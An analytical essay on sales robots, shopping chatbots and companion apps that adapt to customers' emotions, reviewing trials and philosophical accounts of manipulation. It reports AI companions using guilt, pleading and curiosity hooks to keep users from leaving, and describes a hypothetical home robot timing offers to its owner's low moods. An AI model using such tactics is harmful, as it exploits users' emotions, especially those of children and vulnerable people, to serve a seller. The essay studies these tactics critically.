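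More than 100 people each talked to one version of the robot about Bluetooth speakers, then said how likely they were to buy and what they thought of the robot. Those who had talked to the rational version reported significantly higher purchase intentions. Hanschmann and colleagues say the rational style increased purchase intentions, whereas NIM suggests that the emotional style may put buyers off. The study compared only two versions, so its results fit either explanation.

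The reason for the difference isn't clear. Gnewuch, Hanschmann and colleagues drew on theories of trust in their plan for the experiment, but NIM reports that different types of trust don't seem to explain the result. Participants were generally open to the idea of a robot salesperson, and some were enthusiastic, so dislike of the idea doesn't seem to explain it either.

The emotional version appears to have displayed emotion without recognising the customer's, although the paper's title calls the robot "adaptive". NIM's description covers the feelings Saleshat tried to evoke and mentions no attempt to detect any. KIT h-lab's *Personalizing AI Interaction* is an undated advertisement for a student project supervised by Hanschmann. The student was to add emotion recognition to an existing Furhat shopping prototype, which suggests that the prototype didn't have it.

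Saleshat is therefore evidence against having a robot act emotionally with every customer, but it doesn't test whether a robot should adapt to each one. In the invented laptop shop, sympathy raised sales when the robot offered it only to customers flagged as sad, but lowered them when it sympathised with everyone. If most Saleshat participants were calm, as volunteers discussing loudspeakers probably are, the rational version would do better overall even if sympathy worked very well on the few who weren't.

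The result makes false alarms look more harmful, because each time a detector wrongly flags a calm customer as sad, the robot gives that customer something like an emotional version of Saleshat.

The kind of emotion matters too. *The Effectiveness of Robot-Enacted Messages* (2022) reports an experiment with 206 students in Sydney. Each student imagined needing a pick-me-up between classes and chose one of two invented energy drinks, one high in sugar and the other in caffeine. A NAO robot, with a researcher controlling its lines, then suggested switching to the other drink, using a warning designed to cause guilt, a joke with giggling, or plain facts.

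Students who heard the joke rated their intention to buy at 4.48 out of 7, compared with 3.72 for those who heard the guilt message. They also found the robot less manipulative. But the joke did not do significantly better than the plain facts on any measure, so the clearest finding is that guilt worked badly. The researchers suggest that NAO is more convincing when joking than when serious because its face is fixed and its voice is limited.

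The paper's abstract nevertheless says that guilt was more likely to make people change their choice of drink. About a quarter of the students in the guilt group switched, the highest share of the three groups, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.576). The students also knew they would write a graded report on which appeal the robot had used and whether it worked, so they were probably paying much closer attention to the robot's tactics than someone at a vending machine would.

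### Suspicion of a robot that sells

Ordinary shoppers also pay attention to sales tactics. Marketing researchers call people's knowledge of these tactics "persuasion knowledge." A customer who uses it may hear "Buying a computer can be tiring" as the start of a sales pitch.

*Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (Lee and Yi, 2025) reports five experiments comparing human and robot salesclerks, clerks who were and weren't trying to persuade, and robots that looked more or less human. When robots were trying to sell something, a human-like design made them seem less sincere, which affected customers' attitudes and behaviour. Earlier research had mostly emphasised the benefits of making service robots seem like social beings. The results suggest that those benefits may not carry over from a robot that gives directions to one that recommends a product.

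If a robot seems insincere, this probably weakens its expressions of sympathy more than its product information. A customer can check a laptop's battery life on the box, but not whether the robot's concern is more than a sales technique. More accurate emotion recognition wouldn't solve this problem, and might make it worse if she wondered how the robot had guessed her feelings.

Suspicion may matter less when the robot is childlike and the purchase is small. Customers at both bakeries in the 15-day trial rated Sota above the neutral point for trustworthiness, although it was plainly there to sell bread. Bad advice would have cost them about 300 yen, far less than an unsuitable mattress or laptop.

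### Selling by recognised emotion

Some robots have increased sales in real shops. Song, Baba and colleagues' review of earlier trials describes a Pepper robot outside a chocolate shop that drew in more people than a tablet kiosk did and raised total revenue. Two robots in a bakery raised sales without bringing in more customers. A human-looking robot in a department store sold 43 sweaters in ten days and served nearly twice as many customers as a human clerk. These trials lasted days or weeks, so novelty may explain part of the robots' success. Together with the bedding shop trial, they suggest that robots can get attention almost anywhere, but that extra purchases depend much more on what the shop sells, who stops and what the staff do next.

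*Customer Experience and Social Robots* describes a 2022 experiment by Iwamoto and colleagues in which a robot danced to put a store's customers in a good mood and increased sales. The robot danced for everyone and did not need to detect how anyone felt.

No published trial appears to have tested software in a working shop that recognised customers' emotions and changed the sales approach to suit them. The closest work was done in laboratories. Okafuji and colleagues describe a 2017 dress-shopping experiment by Carolis and colleagues. The system estimated people's attitudes, emotions and preferences from their voice, posture and face, and recommended products accordingly. Okafuji and colleagues also cite work by Bertacchini and colleagues as evidence that a robot is more persuasive when it uses estimated emotions and information from social media. Because that robot used both, its success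 would not show how much the emotion estimates contributed.

Newer projects use parts of the same design. In *Human-Like Social Robots in Retail*, a Furhat salesperson in a laboratory adapted its speaking rate, volume and pitch to seem more similar to the customer, while sensors measured the electrical activity of the customer's skin. The robot was not responding to a particular emotion, although matching a quiet, slow voice might look much like sympathy. *An Emotionally Expressive Cat-Like Robotic Guide* describes a robot that shows emotions of its own and is designed for shops without staff.

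Nobody seems to have published such a trial, and one reason may be the number of shoppers it would need. In the invented laptop shop, adapting to emotion raised the share of shoppers who bought from 9.2% to 10.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 21,000 shoppers with the adaptive robot and as many with the plain one. Around 100 groups a day stopped at the bedding shop when Sota was there. At that rate, the trial would take more than a year, even if every group were a potential buyer.

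A better design would run the detector on every customer and randomly assign those it flagged as sad to receive either sympathy or plain information. That would need about 10,000 shoppers, or a little over three months at the same rate. A chain with robots in 20 shops could finish in a week and would not have to publish the result.

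## Selling through online assistants and robots at home

An online assistant serves far more customers than a robot at a shop door, but it collects less information about each one. When someone types on a phone, the software has no face, posture or tone of voice to analyze.

Suppose the woman from the laptop shop looks up the same model on the retailer's website that evening. She opens the credit terms three times, waits forty seconds after the assistant displays a price, then types "never mind". Software could infer from her words and timing that she is discouraged, and a voice assistant could also use her pitch and pace. The inference could be wrong, since she may have been distracted by something unrelated, such as dinner burning.

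A home robot would have better evidence, because it could compare her voice with months of earlier recordings. It could also learn when she tends to say yes. Suppose owners accept half of a robot's suggestions on average, and Kaptein and van Halteren's formula gives that average the weight of 10 observations. For a new owner, the estimate is 50% at any hour. After two months, this owner has accepted 24 of 30 suggestions on evenings when her voice was lower than usual, and 6 of 30 at other times. The estimates are now (24 + 5)/40, or about 73%, for evenings when her voice is lower, and (6 + 5)/40, or about 28%, for other times. If the robot had access to her shop account, its software could delay an offer until the next evening her voice was lower than usual.

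In 2026, companies sold most of the technology needed for a home robot that uses a record of its owner's moods to time sales offers. They sold shopping assistants that recommend products and put them in the customer's basket, and companion robots that they said could recognise emotions. But no company appears to have announced a home robot that combines the two in this way.

Haier, which sells appliances, has much of what it would need to sell them through a home robot. Its companion robot Haiwa chats, follows people around the house, reminds them to take their medicine and controls their appliances, according to 经济参考报, but nothing suggests that it recommends Haier's appliances.

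### Chatbots that raised sales

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven experiments at a large international retail platform. The biggest gain came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. Over two months in 2023, 44,614 customers asked for help with products that the platform sold itself. Two-thirds got the chatbot, and the rest got the platform's usual automatic reply to such questions, which said that no customer service was available.

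Customers who got the chatbot spent 16.3% more on average, or about 27 cents more per customer. The plausible range is wide, from about 5% to 28%. The share of customers who bought something rose from about 6.0% to 7.3%, while the average order did not grow.

The automatic message may have annoyed some people and made the chatbot look better than it was, so the researchers ran further comparisons. Customers who had the chatbot, with a human agent as backup, spent 11.5% more than those who had only human agents, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.1).

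Customers did not return more of what they bought, and their ratings, if anything, rose slightly. Fang and colleagues point out that return rates can undercount dissatisfied customers when sending a product back is too much trouble. That could apply here, since orders averaged about $27 and often came from another country.

The platform did not release the conversations, so the researchers could not check whether the chatbot informed, flattered or consoled customers. They think both better information and more persuasive wording may have contributed to the gains. Across the experiments, the gains were larger among newer, less active and lower-spending customers. These customers have more to learn about the products, but they may also be easier to persuade. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform during the project, and a third was its employee.

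### An agent trained to sell

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a later trial, on 100 websites, of Javo, a sales agent that uses a language model trained specifically for selling. Benjamin Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that operates Javo, so this is the vendor's own study.

The company started with an open language model, Qwen3-32B, and trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations. In one stage, each training example paired two sellers' replies from similar points in different conversations. One reply came before the customer moved towards buying, the other came before the customer stalled or left, and the model learned to favour the first kind. This is the preference training described earlier, with progress towards a sale in place of a thumbs-up. This training would reward kindness and mild pressure equally if both tended to come before a purchase.

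To limit this, the company added training examples that taught the model not to invent discounts or product claims. It also used instructions and filters to guard against false scarcity, false urgency and made-up reviews. A version trained without the extra examples scored slightly higher on a simulated sales benchmark (7.13 against 7.01 out of 10) but much lower on a test of following a shop's policies (58% against 73%).

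From May to September 2026, software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different versions of the websites. Some saw no agent, some saw Javo, and others saw an identical-looking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the usual human chat staff. Both agents introduced themselves as AI, which may have lowered their sales.

Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. A conversation with Javo cost about 2% as much as one with human staff.

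Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, and 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 agent. These figures imply that adding the GPT-5.2 agent cut revenue per visitor by about 6%, although 92% of visitors never wrote to it.

The gap between the two agents is also puzzling. They were identical until a visitor sent a message, so the choice of model could have affected only the 8% of visitors who sent one. Under the assumptions Tannenbaum used to plan the trial, those visitors make about 29% of all purchases. The reported 21.6% rise in their purchase rate would therefore increase total purchases by only about 6%. Much larger orders would have to account for the rest of the 16.9% gap.

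The trial did not test emotion recognition either. In Tannenbaum's analysis of the conversations, Javo asked what customers needed before recommending anything in 82% of them, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2, and resolved an objection in 60%, compared with 39%. These ordinary sales habits may explain Javo's advantage without any reading of mood, though the trial did not vary them separately.

To measure the effect of emotion recognition alone, a shop would have to run the same chatbot with and without an estimate of the customer's mood. In the invented laptop shop example, this test needed about 42,000 shoppers. Fang and colleagues' experiment had slightly more than that in two months. A large retailer could easily run such a trial, and may already have done so privately.

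Tests with simulated customers are quicker but less informative. In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models sell to a customer played by another language model. In Chinese, the strongest models sold about as well as people with junior to intermediate experience, but not as well as experts. Tannenbaum notes that on the English part of the test, scores with one simulated customer correlated only weakly (0.24) with scores with another.

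### Pressure from a shopping chatbot

Javo's filter blocked false claims of scarcity, which can make people decide quickly. Toni (2025), in *AI Nudges in E-Commerce*, asked 220 people to choose a birthday present for up to $50 in a mock online shop. Five groups had a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and a sixth had none. One chatbot emphasised scarcity, one the choices of other shoppers, one personal suggestions and one changing prices, while the fifth simply helped.

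In the scarcity group, 33% of people put something in their basket within 60 seconds, which Toni counted as an impulsive purchase. The figure was 18% in the group that heard about other shoppers' choices. The scarcity group was also the least satisfied, at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for personal suggestions and 4.0 with no chatbot.

Each group had about 37 people, so the 33% is roughly a dozen. Shoppers spent no money when they put a present in the mock basket, and a quick choice can be a good one. Each chatbot kept to one tactic, and Toni, who works at Amazon, did not observe the shoppers' emotions. The experiment suggests that people can act on pressure and dislike the experience, but it can't show whether pressure works better when software times it to a shopper's mood.

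### When users say goodbye

The closest evidence of emotional pressure for commercial purposes comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or source of support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

Users often say goodbye before leaving. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a goodbye, and the share exceeded half in some of the longest conversations. The researchers found these goodbyes with a list of 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". An app therefore doesn't need emotion recognition to find a moment when the user may feel awkward.

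For their audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two people classified the app's reply. They looked for six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user would miss
- implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer a question
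- ignoring the goodbye
- using language of physical restraint

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The average across these five was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time.

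The contrast fits a commercial explanation but doesn't prove one. The companies behind the other apps earned money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they had reasons to keep people talking. But De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether developers had asked for these replies or whether they came from the models' training. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a clingy character may reflect its creator's taste.

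The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Jessie's reply was either neutral or used one of five tactics from the audit, and people could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

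| Jessie's reply | Time spent after it (seconds) | Messages sent after it | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs you by the arm" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint about getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

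Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply. The hint worked best because it made people curious, and it did not make them more eager to quit. People often responded angrily to other replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. In three-quarters of the conversations that continued, the person repeated that they wanted to go, and in 43% they replied politely. Some people reassured Jessie as they left.

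People in this experiment had no relationship with Jessie and had not chosen when to leave. Some of the extra messages also come from the text chat format, because a user who gets a hint about "one more thing" has to send a message to ask what it is.

The commercial value of a single goodbye is also modest. The hint added 82 seconds. If it did the same for every goodbye in the three sets of conversations, the average conversation would be only 9 to 19 seconds longer. The gain would come mainly from the people who talk longest, since they are more likely to say goodbye. None of the experiments measured spending.

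### From an app to a robot

A physical body could make these tactics more effective. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, some people left NAO on after it begged them not to switch it off. Politeness may also matter more when a machine is looking at the person, and a robot that follows its owner around can restart a conversation the owner thought was over. In the companion experiments, a hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so a robot might not need a long relationship to hold someone's attention.

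A robot might also have less effect than the app. A person can walk away from a robot without closing anything, and other people in the room may laugh at its pleading. The app only described grabbing an arm in text, but a robot that did it would frighten people and could injure them. Nobody appears to have run the goodbye experiment with a robot.

In 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four talking toys: a stuffed rocket called Grok, a teddy bear called Kumma, and two small robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Some acted dismayed when testers said they had to leave, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. FlowingData (2025) quotes the group's finding that two of the toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving. The tests show that toys that do this reached the market, but not how often they do it to children or how long children stay as a result.

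Documented cases of a companion robot urging its owner to buy something are harder to find. The best-known example is a thought experiment by the legal scholar Woody Hartzog, in which a family's vacuum cleaner looks up with sad eyes and asks for a software upgrade. The robot ethics researcher Kate Darling retells it in a 2021 book excerpt in Literary Hub. She also describes real cases in which bots on dating apps posed as people and praised products or games to users who were attracted to them.

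### How companion robots and toys earn money

Companion devices on sale in 2026 ranged from a $120 stuffed panda with a chatbot inside, sold under the name GoLabs, to UBTECH's humanoids, which started at 119,800 yuan. Miko 3 and the Loona robot dog fell between them. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) lists both among toys that imitate a trusted friend.

A company that earns money only from the first sale gains little from longer conversations, but one that sells subscriptions needs the owner to keep wanting the robot. Darling's example is Sony's robot dog Aibo, which cost $2,899.99 in 2021 and relied on Sony's servers for part of its memory and computation. Owners needed a subscription to that service. The first three years were free, and Sony had not yet announced the price after that.

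Darling accepts that a subscription is a sensible way to pay for servers, but she worries that the price may come to depend on how much a household would pay to keep its companion "alive". By the time the free period ends, an owner may be too attached to compare prices as they would for a new product. The seller would already know from three years of use how attached the owner is, and would not need to read their emotions that day.

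Companies can also earn money from add-ons, which most of the companion apps in the audit sold. Data may be a third source of income. AI toys can collect children's voices, names and dates of birth, as the consumer group warned in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Miko states in its own notice that it may share some data, according to The National (2025). A record of what upsets or delights a child would be useful to an advertiser, though sharing data is not the same as selling it.

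### Children, lonely people and people with dementia

In Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), 49% of parents had bought AI toys or were considering it. Parents pay for the toys, but it is the child who forms a relationship with the toy and can then ask for the next purchase. Children in the Osaka bakery similarly got their parents to buy the bread Sota recommended.

Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews children's media, tested the AI toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 and rated their overall risk "unacceptable". It objected to features that create emotional attachment and to extensive data collection. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that when testers told toys "I think you're my best friend", the toys agreed. Robbie Torney, who leads the group's AI assessments, said magical thinking is normal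 and healthy in children five and under, but that these toys' responses don't represent real interaction well. Curio, which makes Grem, replied that it designs its products around parental permission and control.

Keeping a child talking can also weaken other protections. In the consumer group's 2026 tests of seven toys, the GoLabs panda and a toy rabbit gave sexually explicit answers, and their safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

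De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research in which AI companions reduced loneliness. They also describe users who reacted with something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Both findings matter to sellers because the more a companion helps someone, the more that person may pay to keep it. Guilt had no effect in the goodbye experiments, but those conversations lasted 15 minutes at most. An appeal to guilt such as "I need you" might work differently after a year of daily conversations.

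None of these sales trials or goodbye experiments reports results for people with dementia, whose memory problems could make ordinary protections fail. Tannenbaum's auditors counted any further push after a clear refusal as a violation. Someone who has forgotten refusing an offer yesterday can't object that she has heard it before, so the rule would protect her only if the robot recorded her refusal and respected it. A less scrupulous seller could use the same record to see which approach had nearly worked.

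Someone other than the user often chooses the robot. The Chinese region of Guangxi bought 35 KZ100 care robots, at about 10,000 yuan each, for welfare homes and community care centres. Their maker says they recognise anxiety and help relieve it, 经济参考报 reports. A care home that has paid in full has no obvious reason to let a robot sell to residents. But a relative who buys a similar robot for a parent living alone may connect it to a shop to reorder groceries, and the parent would then be talking throughout the day to a machine that can spend her money.

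## When adapting to emotion becomes manipulation

People use the word "manipulation" for many kinds of influence, including guilt trips, flattery, nagging and some lies, and philosophers disagree about what these have in common. Three invented cases show how much the definition matters.

A customer in a shop frowns at the specifications of two laptops. The robot's software labels her as confused, so the robot slows down and explains the difference again in plainer words.

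Another customer sounds sad and mentions a terrible week. The robot tells him it is sorry, listens for a few minutes and then recommends a laptop that costs a third more than the one he asked about. Its software selected this approach because sad customers often accept the more expensive model after some sympathy.

A woman starts to cancel the subscription that keeps her companion robot running. The robot lowers its head and says, "Please don't. I'd be so lonely without you."

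Hardly anyone would object to the slower explanation. The consoling robot and the pleading robot both look worse, but a definition of manipulation that covers one may miss the other.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their choice. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison, since people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them. Lying is one way to manipulate someone, but a manipulator can also influence their feelings and desires without lying.

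The sad customer knows that the robot was kind to him, but not that an estimate of his mood led to both the kindness and the more expensive recommendation. In a similar example, Susser and colleagues would condemn a psychiatrist's advertisements as manipulative if the advertiser showed them to people it suspected of depression, at the times of day when it thought they felt worst.

The confused customer may not know about the software either, so the robot's influence on her is partly hidden, but the robot doesn't exploit her confusion. Susser and colleagues make this distinction for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. In their view, whether a nudge is manipulative depends on whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or tries to correct one.

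The plea is harder to classify because nothing about it seems hidden. Susser and colleagues consider an obvious guilt trip a failed attempt at manipulation, because a person who notices it can take it into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats such cases as a serious problem for this definition. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly count them as manipulation.

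The definition could still cover some pleading robots. Suppose the company tested 20 farewells and found that this one worked best on owners who live alone. The woman would know that the robot was asking her to stay, but not that the company had picked those words for someone like her. If every owner heard the same plea, the company would not be hiding this kind of targeting.

Researchers also disagree about what hidden influence damages. Susser and colleagues think it mainly harms autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions for reasons one recognises and endorses. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so claims that a technology reduces autonomy need evidence. For example, the sad customer might have compared the two laptops carefully and still bought the more expensive one.

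### Too little thought, or the wrong feelings

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. It does not have to be hidden. The word "sufficiently" makes manipulation a matter of degree, and it matters because much of ordinary life, such as a friend's cheerful tone of voice, does little to engage anyone's deliberation.

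On this account, the robot would not be manipulating the customer if it only consoled him. Sunstein gives the example of taking someone to lunch to cheer them up, which is harmless if it isn't meant to influence a choice. If the robot then recommends a laptop, the customer has a fair chance to decide when it states the difference in price, explains what the extra money buys and suggests that he sleep on it. He has much less of a chance if it goes straight from sympathy to payment.

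The plea does worse on this test, because a robot's supposed loneliness does not affect whether the subscription is worth its price. Sunstein similarly criticises American banks for urging customers to "STAY PROTECTED" by signing up for costly overdraft programmes. This wording encouraged customers to feel alarmed rather than compare fees.

Barnhill (2016) questions whether deliberation is the right test for manipulation. Sunstein credits her with the point that people might also be manipulated through responses that don't normally involve deliberation. Feeling comforted is a plausible example. People don't reason their way to it, so a robot that comforts someone for a bad purpose hasn't necessarily interrupted any reasoning.

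The philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account deals with feelings more directly. It defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief should be true, attention should be on what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. The slower explanation helps the confused customer meet these standards, but the sad customer may believe that the robot is on his side and feel that he owes it something. The robot's owner may feel guilty about abandoning a machine that can't be lonely.

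An owner might keep paying even though she knows the robot feels nothing, in which case her beliefs would all be true. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover pressure that leads people to act against their better judgement. On this version, the plea manipulates her if she thinks she should cancel but gives in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is not yet clear whether other philosophers will accept this explanation of pressure.

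### Playing on a weakness

Another way to identify manipulation is by what the influence relies on. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example in which a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient agrees to take it. The robot that says it will be lonely puts its owner under similar pressure.

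Confusion is a weakness too, though a less obvious one than sadness or loneliness, and a good teacher looks for it. So detecting a weakness isn't enough to make a robot manipulative. A useful question is whether the influence would still work if the weakness went away. The slower explanation works by ending the customer's confusion, but the sale of the more expensive laptop may depend on the man staying sad until he has paid.

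The four accounts give these answers:

| What makes influence manipulative | Slower explanation | Sympathy, then a dearer laptop | Plea against cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hidden and exploits a weakness | No | Yes, if he can't easily tell that his sadness prompted the offer | Only if the robot targets her in a hidden way |
| It engages too little deliberation | No | Depends on how the robot presents the offer | Yes, to some degree |
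| It induces faulty beliefs, feelings or choices | No | Yes, if he wrongly thinks the robot is on his side | Yes, if she feels guilty or gives in against her judgement |
| It deceives or plays on a weakness | No | Yes, if the sale relies on his sadness | Yes, if it relies on her loneliness or attachment |

The accounts agree about the slower explanation, and most object to the sale that exploits sadness. They disagree most about the plea, although it is the easiest of the three tactics to notice. A designer who tested only for hidden influence could approve a robot that openly begged every customer.

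### Software that intends nothing

Susser et al. and Sunstein both say that manipulation must be intentional. That requirement is hard to apply to a robot that learned its approach from sales data, because it may target sad customers even if nobody at the company decided that it should.

Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, fits this situation better. He argues that manipulators are negligent because they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons for the person to do what the manipulator wants. A company that rewards software only for sales and never checks how it makes them is negligent in this sense. If its managers later read the conversations, see what the robot is doing to sad customers and leave it running, they can no longer say they didn't intend it.

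### Whether disclosure changes the answer

Susser and colleagues doubt that a notice, such as a shop sign saying that its robot estimates customers' emotions, is enough to neutralise manipulation. People need to know who is trying to influence them, what strategy they are using and why. The robot would have to tell the sad customer something like, "You sounded unhappy, so I was gentler with you, because unhappy people tend to spend more when they are treated gently." This would reveal the robot's influence, and the customer would probably leave.

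Sunstein argues that individual consent can justify manipulation but transparency can't. Under his test, a customer who knows about a tactic may still have too little chance to deliberate. For example, even if the pleading robot added, "I am a machine and I don't feel anything," its lowered head might still make it harder for the customer to cancel.

*Should Social Robots in Retail Manipulate Customers?* (Bendel and Alves, 2022) offers some evidence about how people would react. In early 2021, 328 people completed an online questionnaire that described two imaginary encounters with the robot Pepper. In one, Pepper told the customer directly that it had manipulated them, and in the other, the customer found out indirectly.

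| Expected reaction | Pepper told them | They found out indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived or betrayed | 93 (28%) | 143 (44%) |
| Upset | 91 (28%) | 139 (42%) |
| Surprised | 108 (33%) | 93 (28%) |

Honesty reduced the expected sense of betrayal but did not remove it. But Pepper confessed after the manipulation, so the survey can't show what would happen if a robot warned customers beforehand. Most respondents were also guessing about an unfamiliar situation, since only 56 had ever interacted with Pepper and ten had received advice from it.

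### Whether simulated feeling is a lie

Some critics object to robots that display emotion even when nobody is trying to sell anything. Sherry Turkle, who studied how children and elderly people relate to robots, argues that such machines press our "Darwinian buttons". She says they trigger responses that belong to close relationships, such as the urge to nurture, and create an illusion that the affection is mutual. In her words, "simulated feeling is never feeling". Amanda and Noel Sharkey worry particularly about children, because robots can exploit and even amplify children's tendency to anthropomorphise.

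Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, reply that this criticism misunderstands what people do when they treat a machine as if it had feelings. In their example, a man lends a friend his jigsaw and warns him that it is "a bit temperamental". He doesn't believe the saw has moods. He means that his friend should take care, and the friend understands this. In the same way, people can respond socially to a robot without false beliefs about what is inside it.

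Damiano and Dumouchel also see emotional expression as a way for two parties to coordinate, each affecting what the other feels and is ready to do. A robot can take part in this without reporting an inner state. They therefore reject the assumption behind the charge, that an emotion is a private inner state and an expression is false if that state is missing. They add that calling every social robot a fraud makes it impossible to tell good projects, such as a robot that helps autistic children practise social skills, from bad ones, such as a sex robot with a "rape option".

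The reply is more convincing for a robot's smile than for the sentence "I'd be so lonely without you", which describes a feeling that the robot doesn't have. It also doesn't address manipulation, since a robot could manipulate people without deceiving them. Damiano and Dumouchel write that a robot's expressions trigger immediate emotional reactions, without the person having to interpret them. If so, the expressions can affect a customer before she has thought about anything, which is the kind of influence Sunstein's test is meant to identify.

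Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, take a middle position by grading what a machine claims about itself:

- At level 0, it claims no human qualities. A plain robot vacuum cleaner is an example.
- At level 1, it has some human features but makes clear that it is a machine.
- At level 2, it implies that it has intentions of its own, as an exercise coach does by saying "I believe in you!"
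- At level 3, it claims emotions, desires or a lasting self.

The robot that slows down could stay at level 1. The pleading robot is at level 3, and so is the consoling robot if it tells the customer it feels sorry for him. Babel and colleagues think level 1 should be the standard for most uses and would allow level 3 only in rare cases, such as keeping a suicidal person talking. They acknowledge that a tutor or companion might not still work if it kept reminding people it was only a machine.

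They also describe false claims of humanity as a dark pattern, a design that benefits its operator by steering users into choices they would not otherwise make. Most research on dark patterns concerns websites, where a typical example is a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. Dula, Rosero and Phillips (2023), in *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior*, argue that a robot could use its owner's attachment to steer them in the same way. The attachment is one-sided, which leaves children and elderly people especially vulnerable.

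Some experiments contain mild versions of this. In one that Babel and colleagues discuss, a NAO robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It told some of them that its vision system had counted the beans, and others that it would be happy if they used its guess. The emotional appeal had significantly more influence, although the robot's happiness was not evidence of how many beans were in the jar. In another, a cleaning robot called itself "just a poor cleaner" to get someone to move.

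### The comparison with human salespeople

Human salespeople also notice when customers are sad, and some take advantage of it. A minority of respondents in Bendel and Alves' survey concluded that robots should be allowed to do the same. They argued that nobody forces the customer to buy, that people program the robots, and that it would be naive to expect a shop's robot to work only in the customer's interest. Most respondents found manipulative robots unacceptable, though they wanted regulation rather than a ban.

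The minority's argument supports treating robots and people alike, but that could equally mean objecting to both. A salesman who comforts a grieving widow to sell her a more expensive television has behaved badly, even if his colleagues do it too.

Part of the argument still holds despite this objection, because people's expectations matter. Sunstein observes that everyone knows a car company wants to sell cars, so people tolerate advertisements that appeal mostly to their moods. They would not tolerate a friend who studied psychology to get her way with them. A shop robot is more like the car company, but a home robot that its maker advertises as a companion is more like the friend, so its plea is harder to excuse as ordinary salesmanship.

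Not every sales trick does harm. Bendel and Alves remark that customers enjoy compliments and that a shop is not the place for the whole truth about how they look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because so much of it eases awkwardness between people. A robot that compliments a customer's taste in shirts does nothing worse than a polite shop assistant who does the same.

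Robots still differ from human sellers in several ways, including scale. A clerk who speaks to 30 customers a day can try a trick on about 7,000 people in a year, whereas a chain can install it in the robots at every shop overnight. A customer who dislikes one pushy clerk can look for another, but all the chain's robots may behave identically. Scale doesn't make any single sale more manipulative, though, and it also makes mistakes easier to correct. Bendel and Alves think it would be easier to stop a robot from manipulating customers than to stop a salesperson.

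A robot that stores past interactions can learn when a person is easiest to persuade. A clerk may remember a few regular customers, but a robot's software could record every hesitation and what the person bought afterwards. The home robot in the earlier example learned that its owner accepted suggestions far more often on evenings when her voice was low. A human friend might sense something similar, but would rarely have dozens of recorded trials to confirm it.

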